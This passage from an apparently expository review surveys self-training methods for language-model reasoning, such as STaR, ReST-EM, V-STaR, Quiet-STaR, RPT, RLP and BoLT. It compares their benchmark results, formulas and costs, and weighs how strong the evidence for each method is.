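| Dataset | Answers alone | STaR | STaR without restarting | STaR's computation, relative to answers alone |
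|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 61.4 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 50 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 120 times |
| CLadder (cause and effect) | 31.0 | 53.4 | 94.2 | 22 times |
| ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 64.2 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 16 times |
| GSM8K | 61.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 2.3 times |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 57.0 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 17 times |

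STaR's advantage on CommonsenseQA is 0.4 points here, down from 12.5 with GPT-J, and achieving it takes 120 times the computation. The answers-only model did even better when it sampled five answers and took the most common one, reaching 76.4%. STaR's advantage probably shrank because a better-trained model has already learned most of the facts needed for CommonsenseQA, so writing about them adds little. On word problems, where the answer depends on several calculations, STaR still leads by 14 or 15 points.

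These are peak scores from a single run of each method, so small differences mean little. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for GSM8K and SVAMP because the hints lowered accuracy, which is consistent with the small benefit from hints on GSM8K in 2022.

The method in the fourth column differs from STaR only in that each round continues training the latest model instead of going back to the original. This raised average accuracy over 11 combinations of model and dataset from 73.6% to 79.0%. CLadder accounts for 3.7 of those 5.4 points, and without it the average improvement is about 2 points.

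ReST-EM, by contrast, did better when it restarted, but that benefit appeared on a programming benchmark outside the training data, whereas Koh and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it had trained on. Both results fit the view that continued training makes a model more specialized.

Koh and colleagues' own method, AdaSTaR, changes which problems the model attempts. In ten rounds of ordinary STaR on ARC-Challenge, easy problems entered the training set 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. AdaSTaR gives priority to problems that the model has not attempted recently and, among those, to the ones it failed most often. AdaSTaR also repeats more of the easy problems while the model is still weak. It reached 78.0% on CommonsenseQA with about a quarter of STaR's computation. It scored highest on five of the six datasets and tied for the highest score on GSM8K.

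### ReST-EM by round and model size

Singh and colleagues tested whether the loop also helps large models on harder problems. ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS the gains were 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a version for programming, and 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L. The larger model gained slightly more on both benchmarks, even though it started from higher scores.

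Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the third round added only 0.9 points for PaLM 2-L, while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly. Scores on APPS and HumanEval fell in the second round, which Singh and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. APPS has only 2,342 training problems, less than a third as many as MATH.

A single round on only 1,000 MATH problems produced a significant gain, and 4,000 problems did slightly worse than 2,000. Singh and colleagues attribute this drop to random variation between runs, which they lacked the resources to measure. The same variation could also explain the small gain in the third round.

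ReST-EM also outperformed fine-tuning on solutions written by people. The first comparison was uneven because the model could supply up to ten solutions per problem, while the dataset supplied only one. Singh and colleagues therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved and compared training on one human-written solution per problem with training on one model-written solution per problem. The model's own solutions still gave better results.

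One possible reason is that a model's own text is closer to what it would naturally write, so training on it changes the model less. But PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

When PaLM 2-L sampled 64 solutions to each MATH problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 44.0% before fine-tuning to 48.8% after. The fine-tuned model was also more likely to find at least one right answer in k attempts (pass@k), for every k that Singh and colleagues tested. They found no major loss of ability on any BIG-Bench Hard task.

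### V-STaR and the use of failures

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong solutions, which make up most of a model's output on hard problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used these wrong solutions to train a verifier, a second model that ranks solutions when no reference answer is available.

The generator, which writes the solutions, learns much as it does in ReST-EM, except that its training data keeps the correct solutions from every round, along with the dataset's own. In each of three rounds, it writes 16 solutions per problem. The verifier learns from pairs of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. In one problem, Andy walks 50 meters to school, returns home and then walks to the market, covering 140 meters in total. A correct solution subtracts the 100-meter round trip to school and puts the market 40 meters from home, while a wrong one subtracts only 50 and gets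 90.

Hosseini and colleagues trained the verifier with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs. For a correct solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻ to problem c, the loss is

−ln σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), with r(y) = β ln[ V(y | c) / G(y | c) ]

V(y | c) is the probability that the verifier assigns to the solution, and G(y | c) is the probability that the verifier's starting model assigns to it. The constant β controls how far the verifier may move from that model, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Training makes correct solutions more probable relative to wrong ones. At test time, the generator writes many solutions and the system picks the one with the highest V.

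To score this procedure, Hosseini and colleagues calculated how often the top-ranked solution in a random group of k would be right. With N solutions sorted from the verifier's favorite (i = 0) to its least favorite, and αᵢ equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one,

Best-of-k = Σᵢ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × αᵢ / C(N, k)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Suppose a generator writes ten solutions, and the ones ranked first, third, fourth, sixth and eighth are correct. A solution picked at random is right half the time. For groups of four, the formula gives (84 + 35 + 20 + 4) / 210, or 68%, so this verifier adds 18 points.

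With Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in programming than two earlier approaches. These were repeated STaR with several samples per problem and a verifier trained on a single batch of solutions. All the methods had 48 training samples per problem. At test time, however, V-STaR chose among 64 answers while STaR gave one, so much of V-STaR's lead over STaR comes from the extra computation.

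Comparisons among methods that all choose from 64 solutions are more informative. V-STaR beat both the single-batch verifier and a majority vote. It also beat a version that drew all 48 training samples in one round, so samples from an improving generator made better training data. The benefit of adding candidates leveled off at about 16.

Further rounds soon stopped helping here as well. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Over the first three rounds, the verifier improved more than the generator. Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier inside the loop to choose the best eight correct solutions to each problem for training, but found no substantial gain on MBPP.

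### Filtered retraining against online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning can use failures directly, by making them less probable. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, with GRPO and several other methods to measure how much this helps. The methods were trained on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems, using 1,024 problems per iteration and four samples per problem.

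RAFT++, an improved version of RAFT, adds a safeguard from reinforcement learning. It stops pushing a token's probability up once that probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value when the model wrote the sample. With ε at 0.2, a token that started at 0.50 gets no further push above 0.60. This prevents a few tokens from changing drastically before the model generates new samples.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem at a temperature of 1.0.

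| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct samples | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct samples, with the safeguard | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of correct and wrong samples | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | All samples, rewarded +1 or −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | All samples, with a second network predicting the reward | 52.5 | 26.9 |
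| GRPO | All samples, compared with the group's average | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to falling entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and improvement slowed once entropy settled at a low level. A model with low entropy rarely tries a different approach, so it finds few new solutions to learn from.

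They tested this by raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 for the Llama model, which gives the probabilities of unlikely tokens more room to grow. Entropy stayed more stable, and the modified RAFT++ outperformed the original later in training. This supports the explanation, although the change could also have helped in some other way.

Training on wrong samples did not always help. Plain Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models, and it improved most when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems for which all four samples were wrong. These problems already have no effect on training in GRPO. When they also removed the problems for which all four samples were correct, the method scored 56.4% and 28.5% on the two models, about the same as GRPO. Much of GRPO's advantage over plain Reinforce may therefore come from excluding these problems.

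### When the samples come from an old model

RAFT in that experiment is closer to online reinforcement learning than STaR is, because it draws new samples after every small batch. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested the simplest form of filtered fine-tuning, drawing all the samples once from the model before fine-tuning it. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and report a count, sum or median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and each training set had at most 100 problems.

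| Training problems | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| The 73 mixed problems that the model solved in some but not all of eight attempts | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of filtered fine-tuning on each training set and used an existing recipe for GRPO. Both methods also had 19,200 samples in the first two rows. GRPO ignores uninformative problems, which could by itself explain its advantage, but giving filtered fine-tuning the same selection did not help (third row).

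Three rounds of the loop on the 73 problems, each with samples from the latest model, reached 70.1% and closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO drew new samples 300 times. More frequent sampling might close more of the gap, which would fit the near tie that Xiong and colleagues found, but Chaudhry did not test more than three rounds. Chaudhry's experiment also differs from theirs in task, model and amount of data.

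GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems. On these, the untrained model scored 29.0%, filtered fine-tuning scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. But when the untrained model had 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, it solved 98% of them, slightly more than the GRPO models did. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

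Chaudhry's control runs show that better formatting can easily be mistaken for better reasoning. The figures above are for greedy decoding. With random sampling, filtered fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.5% to more than 51%. GRPO with a reward for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy even more, to 60.3%, while greedy accuracy fell to 63.7%. Xiong and colleagues reported only sampled accuracy, so better formatting may also explain part of the large improvement over their untrained models. It is less likely to explain the differences between their trained models.

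### The benchmarks today

GSM8K and MATH are now too easy to separate the leading models, and researchers use them mostly to compare training methods on small models. Much of the progress came from better starting models. GPT-J scored 10.7% on GSM8K after 46 rounds of STaR, while Qwen 2.5 3B, with half as many parameters, scored 61.0% in Koh and colleagues' experiment after training on answers alone.

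Before Xiong and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. PaLM 2-L reached about the same score on MATH after three rounds of ReST-EM. Their GRPO training raised Qwen's score to 81.3%.

People score about 89% on CommonsenseQA, and some of its questions have no clear answer. In one, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options include both an airport and a train station, and the reference answer is the train station. A model that gets such questions right may just have learned the habits of the people who wrote them, so small differences near the top of the scale are not good evidence of better reasoning. AdaSTaR's 78.0% comes from a small model and does not indicate how the strongest current models would do.

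### Filtered solutions in current training

Developers still train models on their own correct solutions, but usually as one stage of a longer process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An earlier version, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on thousands of readable reasoning examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

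DeepSeek then ran the generate-and-filter step on a large scale. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company sampled solutions from the model produced by reinforcement learning and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct responses. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on this collection started again from the base model, as each round of STaR does. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed.

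In this design, reinforcement learning finds better solutions, and filtered fine-tuning transfers them to a fresh model along with other skills. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods, notes that Alibaba trained its larger Qwen 3 models in much the same way. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. Its developers filtered the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning, used it to train a new model from the pretrained checkpoint, and then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning.

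Other developers put the filter before reinforcement learning, so that the model starts with usable behavior:

- **Weather analysis.** *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on their own successful attempts to answer weather questions with software tools. An attempt had to give a fully correct answer and use the required tool. The developers kept at most two per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer steps. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 31.7% of attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%.
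- **Multi-step tasks.** The developers of *T²PO* (2026) used one pass of filtered fine-tuning to reduce badly formed actions. Too much of it weakened the model's reasoning and made the later reinforcement learning less effective.

The same filter often selects work by a stronger model, which makes the process distillation instead of self-improvement. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks in each of three software environments, then kept 40,820 successful attempts and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them.

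Current pipelines keep the middle steps of the loop that Betz and colleagues proposed, in which a model writes solutions, a filter selects some, and the model is fine-tuned on them. They typically run these steps once or twice and use reinforcement learning for most of the iterative improvement. They also tend to select solutions by correctness rather than gain.

One exception is the product recommendation system in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026). A teacher model writes several elaborations of a customer's history, and a second model measures how much each one raises the log-probability of the item the customer chose, compared with a prediction from the history alone. The developers reject any elaboration that does not improve the prediction and fine-tune on the best of the rest. The selection rule is almost the same as the one from 2021,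 but it is applied to another model's writing.

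## Running the loop on ordinary text

So far the loop has needed questions whose answers someone has written and checked. With ordinary text, nobody has to write or check answers, because a program can cut a document at any point and treat the text before the cut as the problem and the text after it as the reference answer. The no-elaboration baseline is then the model's usual next-token probability. An elaboration, which papers in this area usually call a thought, scores well if it makes the following words more probable.

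### One step of a proof

Suppose a web page proves that the square of an odd number is odd. The model has read "Let n = 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 =", and the page continues with "2(2k² + 2k) + 1". Without an elaboration, the model gives the next token, "2", a probability of 0.2, because the writer could equally have written 4k(k + 1) + 1. The model then writes the elaboration "An odd number is twice a whole number plus one, so take 2 out of the first two terms." The probability rises to 0.8, and its natural log rises by 1.39.

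An elaboration helps far less at most positions. After "2(2k² + 2k", for example, the closing bracket is almost certain even without one. If an elaboration raises the bracket's probability from 0.98 to 0.99, its log probability rises by only 0.01.

An elaboration that led to 4k(k + 1) + 1 would be just as good mathematically, but it would count as harmful because it would make "2" less probable. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes the more general objection that raw text contains no objective test of correctness, so a reward for predicting it is only a proxy.

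### Quiet-STaR

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended STaR from question sets to web pages. In it, Mistral 7B writes a short elaboration after every token of the text. Writing these one at a time would be far too slow, so the method writes them in parallel.

A single pass over a text produces a next-token distribution at every position. Quiet-STaR samples one token from each distribution, which starts a separate elaboration at every position, and each further pass adds one token to all of them. An attention mask restricts each elaboration to its own earlier tokens and the text before it. Generating 16-token elaborations for a 256-token passage takes about 16 passes instead of 4,096, though each pass handles many more tokens.

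An untrained model's elaborations mostly make its predictions worse. Quiet-STaR therefore adds a small network, the mixing head, which sets a weight w at each token and combines the predictions made with and without the elaboration:

ln p(mixed) = w × ln p(without) + (1 − w) × ln p(with)

When w is close to 1, the elaboration has almost no effect, so early training does little damage.

The reward for an elaboration is the log-probability of the next several tokens under the mixed prediction, minus the average for the other elaborations sampled at the same position. Looking several tokens ahead makes the reward depend less on the exact next word. Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them, though they acknowledge that this may introduce bias. The model learns only from elaborations that score above the average. An elaboration with a positive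 reward may still predict the text worse than no elaboration would, and the mixing head has to compensate for that.

The researchers trained the model on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and separately on C4, a broader sample of the web. They then tested it on the benchmarks without first training it on them.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.9 | 36.3 |
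| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1 | 42.6 |

The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer without writing out a solution. When it wrote solutions to a sample of 128 problems, taking the most common of eight answers to each gave 40.6% accuracy before Quiet-STaR training and 47.7% after.

Longer elaborations gave larger improvements, but in several runs the scores fell later in training. Quiet-STaR hardly improved prediction on the average token. It helped mainly on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

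The elaborations are mixed. In one, the model begins to write the equation for making magnesium nitride, which helps it predict that the text will describe heating the metal next. Another is closer to a rough draft of the next words than to reasoning about them. A page on proofs says that one step tends to be "trickiest for students", and the model's elaboration before those words is "in some sense - to be the more difficult".

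### Keeping the benefit without the elaborations

Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, reproduced the improvement on Mistral 7B and found a similar one on Qwen2.5 7B. They also found that with 16-token elaborations, Mistral took 0.74 seconds instead of 0.03 to produce its first token, and 53 seconds instead of 3 to generate 128 tokens.

Their own method shortens the elaborations in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8. A final stage of reinforcement learning removes them. The reward at each token increases with how well the model predicts without an elaboration, compared with the version that still writes one. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

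| Method | Tokens per elaboration | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | None | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2 | 57.5 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5 | 49.3 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | None | 41.0 | 54.4 |

The final version is as fast as the original model and keeps most of the improvement, so most of the gain does not depend on writing elaborations when the model answers. Elaborations may not have caused the gain at all. The main comparison does not include a copy of the model trained for equally long on the same pages without elaborations, and the staged method also trains for longer than plain Quiet-STaR.

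Huang and colleagues also measure accuracy in an unusual way. They divide the probability of the reference answer by the total probability of all the permitted answers, which they describe as the procedure Quiet-STaR used. A score of 47% therefore reflects how confident the model is in the right answers, not how many questions it gets right.

### A match-or-nothing reward

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT; Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward. The model reasons at length about what comes next, then states its prediction. It receives 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. For example, if the text after "Electric force grows with charge" is "size", a prediction of "magnitude" receives 0.

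Dong and colleagues applied the correctness filter to the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and trained the model with GRPO. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from easy tokens, where all eight attempts succeed, so they first used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find and discard them.

Training started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly in held-out solutions, at three levels of difficulty.

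| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The starting model was almost useless at this task when it reasoned before predicting, so most of what RPT taught it was how to reason about the next token without losing track of it. The net gain over direct prediction was 3 to 4 points, and it required a long passage of reasoning before every token.

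The training carried over modestly to ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, and from 51.2% to 56.3% on a set of 200 questions with checkable answers. Further reinforcement learning on similar questions raised the RPT model's accuracy to 58.3% and the starting model's to 52.7%.

A third copy, trained on the same solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, fell to 10.7% and recovered only to 13.0%. This comparison is only weak evidence for RPT. The solutions are short and contain no exploratory reasoning, so imitating them probably taught the model to stop reasoning at length, which would lower its score regardless of what else it had learned.

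### RLP and the copy that does not think

*RLP*, from a team led by Nvidia, comes closest to the selection rule that Betz and colleagues proposed. For an elaboration e and the actual next token x, the reward is the log gain

r(e) = ln p(x | text, e) − ln p̄(x | text)

where p is the model in training and p̄ is a copy that predicts the token without an elaboration. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the elaboration's tokens and includes no ordinary next-token training.

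After each step, the copy moves slightly towards the model:

copy ← 0.999 × copy + 0.001 × model

*RLP* gives a reason for both parts of this design. If the copy never changed, the model would gradually improve on it and be rewarded for general improvement instead of for useful elaborations. If the copy always matched the model, the difference between their predictions would shrink towards zero, which could encourage degenerate strategies. A lagging copy is recent enough for a fair comparison but hard for the model to manipulate, because the model would have to worsen its own predictions before the copy's got worse.

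Under the published formulas, however, the copy cannot affect training. RLP subtracts the group's average from each reward, so the copy's prediction cancels out, just as a no-elaboration baseline does under GRPO. In an example from the paper, four elaborations have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. After subtracting the average and multiplying by 4/3 to correct for the small group, the model trains on −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If a weaker copy raised every reward by 0.4, these four numbers would not change.

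The team tried four speeds for the copy and got average scores between 38.8% and 39.5%. If the copy cancels out, those differences are just random variation between runs. The copy is still useful for measuring whether elaborations help.

*RLP* defends giving the least harmful elaboration a positive weight because moving probability from worse elaborations to less harmful ones still raises the average reward. That is correct, but in experiments on long answers by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the same kind of comparison made elaborations shrink to almost nothing.

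Two propositions connect the reward to prediction:

- **The reward measures better prediction.** Averaged over the tokens that could come next, an elaboration's reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p for the actual token. Raising the expected reward therefore means predicting text better than the copy does.
- **The average reward is a cautious estimate.** It never exceeds the improvement from averaging the model's predictions over all its elaborations, which is the marginal likelihood again. The reason is Jensen's inequality, as with JEPO.

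Neither proposition implies that the elaborations are sound or that the model will answer questions better.

### What RLP improved, and what fell

The team trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on a billion tokens of general text and a second copy on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction. For a larger test, they took Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 after 19.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and applied RLP for another 250 million tokens. They compared the result with the same model after the full 20 trillion tokens of pretraining.

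| Benchmark | 1.7B, untrained | 1.7B, ordinary training | 1.7B, RLP | 12B, ordinary training | 12B, RLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | 48.5 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 70.6 | 57.2 |
| Minerva | 15.3 | 19.0 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 39.5 |
| MMLU | 50.1 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 54.1 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.2 | 27.8 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 53.1 |
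| GPQA, greedy | 25.3 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 25.3 | 39.9 |
| GPQA, sampled | 27.5 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 22.5 | 48.9 |
| Overall average | 31.9 | 32.9 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 61.3 |

The published overall averages for the smaller model (30.3, 30.9 and 36.0) are too low because the mathematics average is the sum of five scores divided by six. The table corrects this.

RLP lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's score on AMC 2023 by 13 points, or about five of the 40 problems, and its score on MATH-500 by 1.3 points. The smaller model's sampled accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by half a point. Ordinary training on the same text produced nearly all of the smaller model's improvement in mathematics. RLP's lead over ordinary training on that model comes mostly from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and ordinary training lowered the MMLU score.

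The 12-billion-parameter model's 18.5-point rise probably overstates the change in its reasoning. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the RLP version led the other by only 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%) and was behind on sampled MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Part of the early lead may have come from a better answer format. In another test, the team applied RLP to a much earlier Nemotron checkpoint that scored 11.6% on MMLU. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would give 25%, so that checkpoint must often have failed to give a usable answer.

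Other results are more favorable. The small model averaged 43.4% after RLP on 170 million tokens of reasoning-oriented text, compared with 38.0% after ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, which took about the same computation. These averages leave out one of the mathematics benchmarks, so they are not comparable with the table. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 60.7% to 65.0%.

Elaborations needed a high token limit. The small model scored 42.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens but 24.7% with a limit of 512, below the untrained model's 34.0%.

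The team also ran RPT on the small model. With the same number of input tokens, RLP scored 43.4% and RPT 41.7%. With the same amount of computation, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. A graded reward should help most with a weak model, whose exact guesses are often all wrong. The original RPT experiments started from a much stronger model.

### BoLT: rounds of inferring and retraining

Quiet-STaR, RPT and RLP update the model continually, whereas BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts) works in rounds, as Betz and colleagues suggested. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, which introduced BoLT, treats web text as the compressed result of its writers' thinking. The model tries to recover the missing background and steps behind each passage, then trains on the passage together with the recovered text.

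The model sees the passage while it writes the elaboration, so the passage works as a hint. One way to exploit the hint is to copy the passage into the elaboration, which makes it trivially predictable. BoLT guards against this with the way it selects among samples. For earlier text c, passage a and elaboration e, it draws several samples and picks one at random, with odds proportional to

weight = p(e | c) × p(a | c, e) / q(e | c, a)

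Here q is the probability of writing the elaboration with the passage in view. Suppose one sample copies the passage. It makes the passage very likely (0.9), but the model would almost never write it without seeing the passage (0.0001). Another sample gives a real reason, which makes the passage less likely (0.3) but which the model is much more likely to write without seeing the passage (0.01). If q is 0.1 for both, the weights are 0.0009 and 0.03, and BoLT picks the real reason 97% of the time.

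In the retraining data, each elaboration is equally likely to go before or after its passage. Putting it before teaches the model to think ahead, while putting it after teaches the model to infer the thinking behind a finished text. The retrained model can then write the elaborations for the next round.

All the experiments used mathematical web pages and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote all the elaborations, so there was no bootstrapping. Each version below trained on about 8 billion tokens in total.

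| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Web text with GPT-4o-mini's elaborations | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The often-quoted 25.4% on MATH therefore shows how much a small model can learn from a stronger model's elaborations, not how far a model can improve with its own.

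The bootstrapping experiment used GPT-4o-mini's elaborations only for a starting set of 240 million tokens. TinyLlama then wrote its own elaborations for a fixed collection of 1.92 billion tokens, sampling four per passage. Each round retrained the original TinyLlama on the new elaborations for about 13 billion tokens, so any improvement had to come from better elaborations.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, accuracy on MATH over five repeated runs rose through three rounds and leveled off in the fourth. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them. When the models were fine-tuned on MATH's training problems before each test, accuracy kept improving through the fourth round. The bootstrapped models also beat a copy trained repeatedly on the raw text with the same amount of computation.

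When the researchers increased the number of samples drawn per passage for the first round's training data from one to two, four and eight, MATH accuracy and the likelihood of held-out text improved with each increase. But accuracy on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt fell over successive rounds, though it stayed above that of models trained on raw text.

In another experiment, each round used new text and continued from the latest version of the model. The researchers compared having that version write the elaborations with having an earlier version write them for all later rounds. The latest version's elaborations gave better results, and the advantage grew with each round. This is the most direct evidence on ordinary text that the cycle itself helps.

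### Cost, teachers and scale

| Method | Largest model | Training text | Help from a stronger model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | 7 billion parameters | About 0.2 million tokens, by Huang and colleagues' count | None | An elaboration for every token, in training and in use |
| RPT | 14 billion | 4,428 problems with solutions | Starts from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Eight long attempts per chosen token |
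| RLP | 14 billion | Mostly 170 million to 1 billion tokens | None required | 16 elaborations of up to 2,048 tokens per document; steps take 2.25 times as long as in fine-tuning |
| BoLT | 1.1 billion | 1.92 billion tokens per round, or 7.7 billion over four rounds of new text | GPT-4o-mini writes the first elaborations | Four samples per passage, then full retraining |

RLP's token count overstates its coverage. RLP rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document, so the model practiced on a tiny fraction of the text. BoLT covers every passage, and because it writes its elaborations before training begins, it can spread that work over many ordinary machines.

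### Larger runs and a harder comparison

The largest runs add elaborations to text without repeating the cycle. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent gains from adding generated reasoning to pretraining text, with up to 100 billion training tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) cuts each document into equal pieces and inserts an explanation averaging 424 tokens at every cut. This improved prediction of held-out documents more than rephrasing did. BoLT's developers had found no such improvement from elaborations on mathematical web text.

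*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines the two approaches. The model first trains on text with elaborations inserted, then uses reinforcement learning to learn to think before continuing a document. A judge model decides whether the continuation is close enough to the real one, whereas RPT requires the exact words. Nobody seems to have repeated BoLT's rounds on a larger model.

The most demanding test so far produced unfavorable results for this kind of reinforcement learning. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model, and two kinds of mathematical text: 421,000 short solutions written by people, and 152,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 that all reached correct answers. The study compared several ways of using the short solutions, each followed by the same reinforcement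 learning on checkable problems. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems.

| Use of the short solutions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning on the long traces only | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the short solutions, then on the long traces | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the long traces, then RPT | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the long traces, then predicting whole sentences | 63.6 |
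| Fine-tuning on both kinds of text together | 67.4 |

RPT improved results by about 5 points over leaving the short solutions out. But simply mixing the two kinds of text helped more, and RPT used over 60 times as much computation. Earlier comparisons left out this option because their models were fine-tuned on bare text alone. The mixed model also looked by far the worst before the final stage, averaging 27.5% on nine benchmarks when the others were above 45%. Its answers were badly formatted, but reinforcement learning soon fixed the formatting.

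To see what the model had learned from RPT, Tang, Fang and colleagues tracked 2,048 of the supposedly difficult tokens during training. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%, but throughout training the model could predict about 48% of the tokens without reasoning. Its reasoning shrank to a few stock phrases that completed the nearby text. Forcing the reasoning to stay longer and more varied slightly lowered the final scores, as did adding RPT after the mixed fine-tuning.

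These results apply most clearly to developers who already have a stronger model's reasoning traces, because every version in the test trained on such traces. The test also covered only mathematical training text and one mixing ratio. Tang, Fang and colleagues did not run RLP, whose graded reward had outperformed RPT's on a smaller model. No one has yet compared either RLP or BoLT with mixed fine-tuning.

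## When an elaboration raises accuracy for the wrong reason

An elaboration's score measures whether it makes a particular model more likely to give the reference answer. A high score does not mean that the elaboration's steps are valid or that the model relied on them. On ChainRuler, for example, GPT-2's elaborations helped largely by repeating the right word more often.

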